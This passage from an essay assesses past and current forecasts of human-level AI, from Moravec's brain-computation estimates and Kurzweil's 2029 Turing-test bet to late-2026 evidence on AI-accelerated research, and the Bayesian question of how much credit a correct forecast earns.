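Moravec made other forecasts both before and after his forecast of strong AI by about 2010. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives his own history of them. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs a trillion operations a second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. His 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* describes a way of reaching human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, if people spent as much on it as on weapons laboratories. Nobody spent that much, so it would be harsh to count all of these forecasts as plain failures.

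His most careful attempt came later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, whose job robot-vision programs can partly imitate:

1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

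Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov the year before, had the equivalent of one-thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used for chess, and one-thirtieth is the figure needed to make the estimate agree with Deep Blue's computing power.

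He predicted that hardware with the power of a brain would become cheap in the 2020s and reach home computers before 2030. He expected machines to take much longer to match human abilities. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected the flood to cover "within another half century", or by about 2048.

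The hardware forecast did well. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 bought roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2023, five times what Moravec called for, although a calculation on a modern graphics chip is not quite equivalent to one of his instructions. Computers this powerful have not led to humanlike robots, so the forecast's success is little evidence for the linking premise.

Moravec's evidence for that premise was the history of AI. He argued that the field stalled from 1960 to 1990 because its researchers had only computers that ran about a million instructions a second, and that it revived once they got faster ones. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson said, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up progress.

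AI companies have since done something similar, putting enormous computing power behind a few systems, which improved a great deal. This supports Moravec's link between computing and ability, but he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when people were so cheap. Yet in the same paper he describes large computers at a factory training a program once, after which the makers copy it into any number of robots. That is close to how companies now produce language models. A program that can be copied a million times is worth developing on an expensive machine, so Moravec already had what he needed for a better forecast.

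Machines have not acquired human skills entirely in the order Hans Moravec expected. They could prove theorems fairly early, as he predicted, but they learned to hold a conversation long before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, although he had ranked social interaction among the hardest skills for them to match.

### What counts as a hit in 2029?

Only one of the several versions of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has rules. It is a 2002 bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who predicted that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil describes a contest with three judges, three human contestants and one computer. Under the full rules, each judge interviews every contestant by text for two hours, and the computer must fool at least two judges.

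Much easier tests exist. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil found the program unconvincing and published his conversation with it. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real success. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a character, people took it for the human 73% of the time. By that standard, Kurzweil's forecast came true four years early.

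Two hours with a suspicious expert is much harder, and doing "everything that any human being can do" is harder still. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the gaps that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saw in April 2026: AI systems did not keep learning from experience, lost track of information over long tasks, and still made basic mistakes in logic.

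Kurzweil has not used this room for interpretation to move his dates. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that he still stands by both 2029 and 2045. A success in 2029 would only slightly support the 2045 date. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* explains that he expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to artificial systems, and no chatbot can show whether that will work.

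### The evidence at the end of 2026

Some recent results would have astonished almost everyone in 2005. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prepared with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a week, a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of successful technical checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

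Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Inc. Russia points out that physics, chemistry and biology need real experiments, which AI can't speed up. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be strong evidence that AI can match humans in mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can match their other abilities.

Forecasters have paid more attention to AI's part in AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

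Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback could sustain itself. They mean that progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding researchers and computers. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × response of the index to better algorithms > 1.

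They put the return to research at about 1, meaning that algorithms have improved in proportion to the effort spent on them. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the efficiency of the algorithms grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

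But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest rise would be 19% a point (2^(1/4) = 1.19), which is above the threshold. These figures are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is getting stronger. They mention that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also list things that could stop the acceleration, including shortages of computing power and local opposition to data centres, which led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in three months.

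METR's estimate doesn't contradict theirs. AI can double the speed of research at a company that is also buying more chips every month, even if progress would slow once the buying stopped. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast doesn't need the feedback to sustain itself either, since machines could reach human level while budgets keep growing. The finding matters more for Good's intelligence explosion.

The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because real work is messier. He uses OpenAI's internal data to show that the 80% task horizon of its AI on real research grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. METR's estimate, however, is about Anthropic, and Naam has little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures in the same detail. Naam and METR may therefore disagree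 partly because they looked at different companies.

Current forecasts of AGI differ almost as much as this evidence allows. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares some of them and complains that the boldest, from the annual *State of AI Report*, is just the words "AGI 2027" with no definition. The report scored its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Inc. Russia gives Legg's new estimate, and Tom's Guide gives Hassabis's.

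| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers good enough for a company to prefer them to the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that beats a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |

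The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, so some of its members may have changed their minds since. Hassabis certainly has. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, but he has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks Lifland and colleagues are a little too confident about 2027, and that many people who revised their dates after METR's estimate should have done so months earlier, on evidence they already had.

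Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now slightly later than Legg's expected date for AGI and at the late end of Hassabis's range, but still two decades before the panel's median. Events have made his forecast much more plausible than it looked in 2005, but it hasn't yet come true.

### What a correct date would prove

Suppose everyone eventually agrees that AGI arrived between 2026 and 2032, within three years of the date Kurzweil forecast. How much credit would his method deserve?

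Someone who picked a year at random from a century would come that close about 7% of the time, because seven of the hundred years would count. Perhaps a good method would do it 50% of the time. A good method would then be about seven times as likely as a random guess to come that close. A reader who had given Kurzweil's method a 20% chance of being good should raise that to 64%.

It gets weaker if we notice the forecaster only because he won. Even when nobody has any skill, somebody is likely to be right if enough people guess:

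| People guessing at random | Chance that at least one is within three years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 95 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the number of predicted dates for human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. Those dates weren't spread evenly over a century, but there are so many that chance would be enough to explain an accurate one.

Suppose that 100 people each name a year, one using a good method and the rest guessing. On average, the good method produces 0.5 correct forecasts and the 99 guesses produce 6.93. If we know only that a forecaster was right, the chance that they used the good method is 0.5/(0.5 + 6.93), or about 7%. If twenty of the hundred had used good methods, that chance would be 64%. Being right multiplies the odds that a forecaster used a good method by about seven in both cases, so the difference comes from how many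 of the hundred were guessing.

This discount applies less to Kurzweil. He has given the same date, 2029, since 1999, and he became famous for it while many experts considered it too optimistic. If the date proves right, he won't have been picked out afterwards from a hundred forgotten forecasters. The discount applies more to Moravec because he named several dates. Someone who names four widely spaced years has a 28% chance that one of them will be close.

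Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they share a method. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, but like Moravec and Kurzweil he started by estimating the brain's processing power and asking when computers would match it. Suppose each forecast alone would triple the odds of an early date. Three independent forecasts would multiply the odds by 27, raising a 10% belief in an early date to 75%. If all three rest on the same argument, the odds only triple, and the belief rises to 25%. The forecasts by Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil are much closer to one shared argument than to three independent ones.

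One way to tell luck from skill is to check the method's other predictions. Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, and he seems to have been right that this would matter greatly for AI. But he also predicted that the price would fall faster and faster and that brain scans would supply the software, and neither happened. His date could still turn out right because two errors offset each other. Computers improved more slowly than his formula predicted, but companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system, while he was considering what $1,000 would buy. A correct date would then show that he was right to emphasize computing power, but it would be a poor reason to trust his formula for the next twenty years.

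### When sceptics are wrong

Sceptics have made wrong forecasts too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd counts his own forecasts as too slow, although people had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

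These failures are evidence against the sceptics' judgment, just as missed dates are evidence against Moravec's. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was nearly four times as likely as superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts by nearly four to one. That doesn't show the experts are right about the singularity, which is very different from winning an Olympiad medal. Todd's eighteen months also covered a single period of rapid progress, when somebody who is always optimistic would have scored well.

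A collection of failed predictions can mislead. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists predictions whose deadlines passed without the promised machine, along with some that are still open. It includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Because the list leaves out predictions that came true, readers can't use it to work out how often AI forecasters are right. It also includes a 1958 forecast by Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The deadline passed without a computer champion, but anyone who concluded in 1968 that it would never happen was wrong.

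Sceptics can also be right about the obstacles and wrong about what follows. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips could not shrink much further. Their smallest details were approaching the wavelength of the light used to make them, stray atoms were spoiling the circuits, and the chips would soon produce too much heat. These problems were real, but research laboratories already had possible solutions, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them. There were similar warnings in 1996 that chip progress would last only about another decade. Moravec was right to dismiss them, but partly for a wrong reason. He expected new components based on quantum interference to start taking over, but manufacturers kept improving ordinary transistors instead. The engineers were also partly right about heat, which ended the rise in clock speeds.

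Kapor may yet provide another example. In his 2002 essay *Why I Think I Will Win*, he argued that a machine without a body or a human life could not pass for human in conversation. A program that fooled two of the three judges would refute him. But if 2029 ends without a pass because nobody organised the 24 hours of interviews the test requires, Kapor could win the bet even if his argument about machines is wrong.
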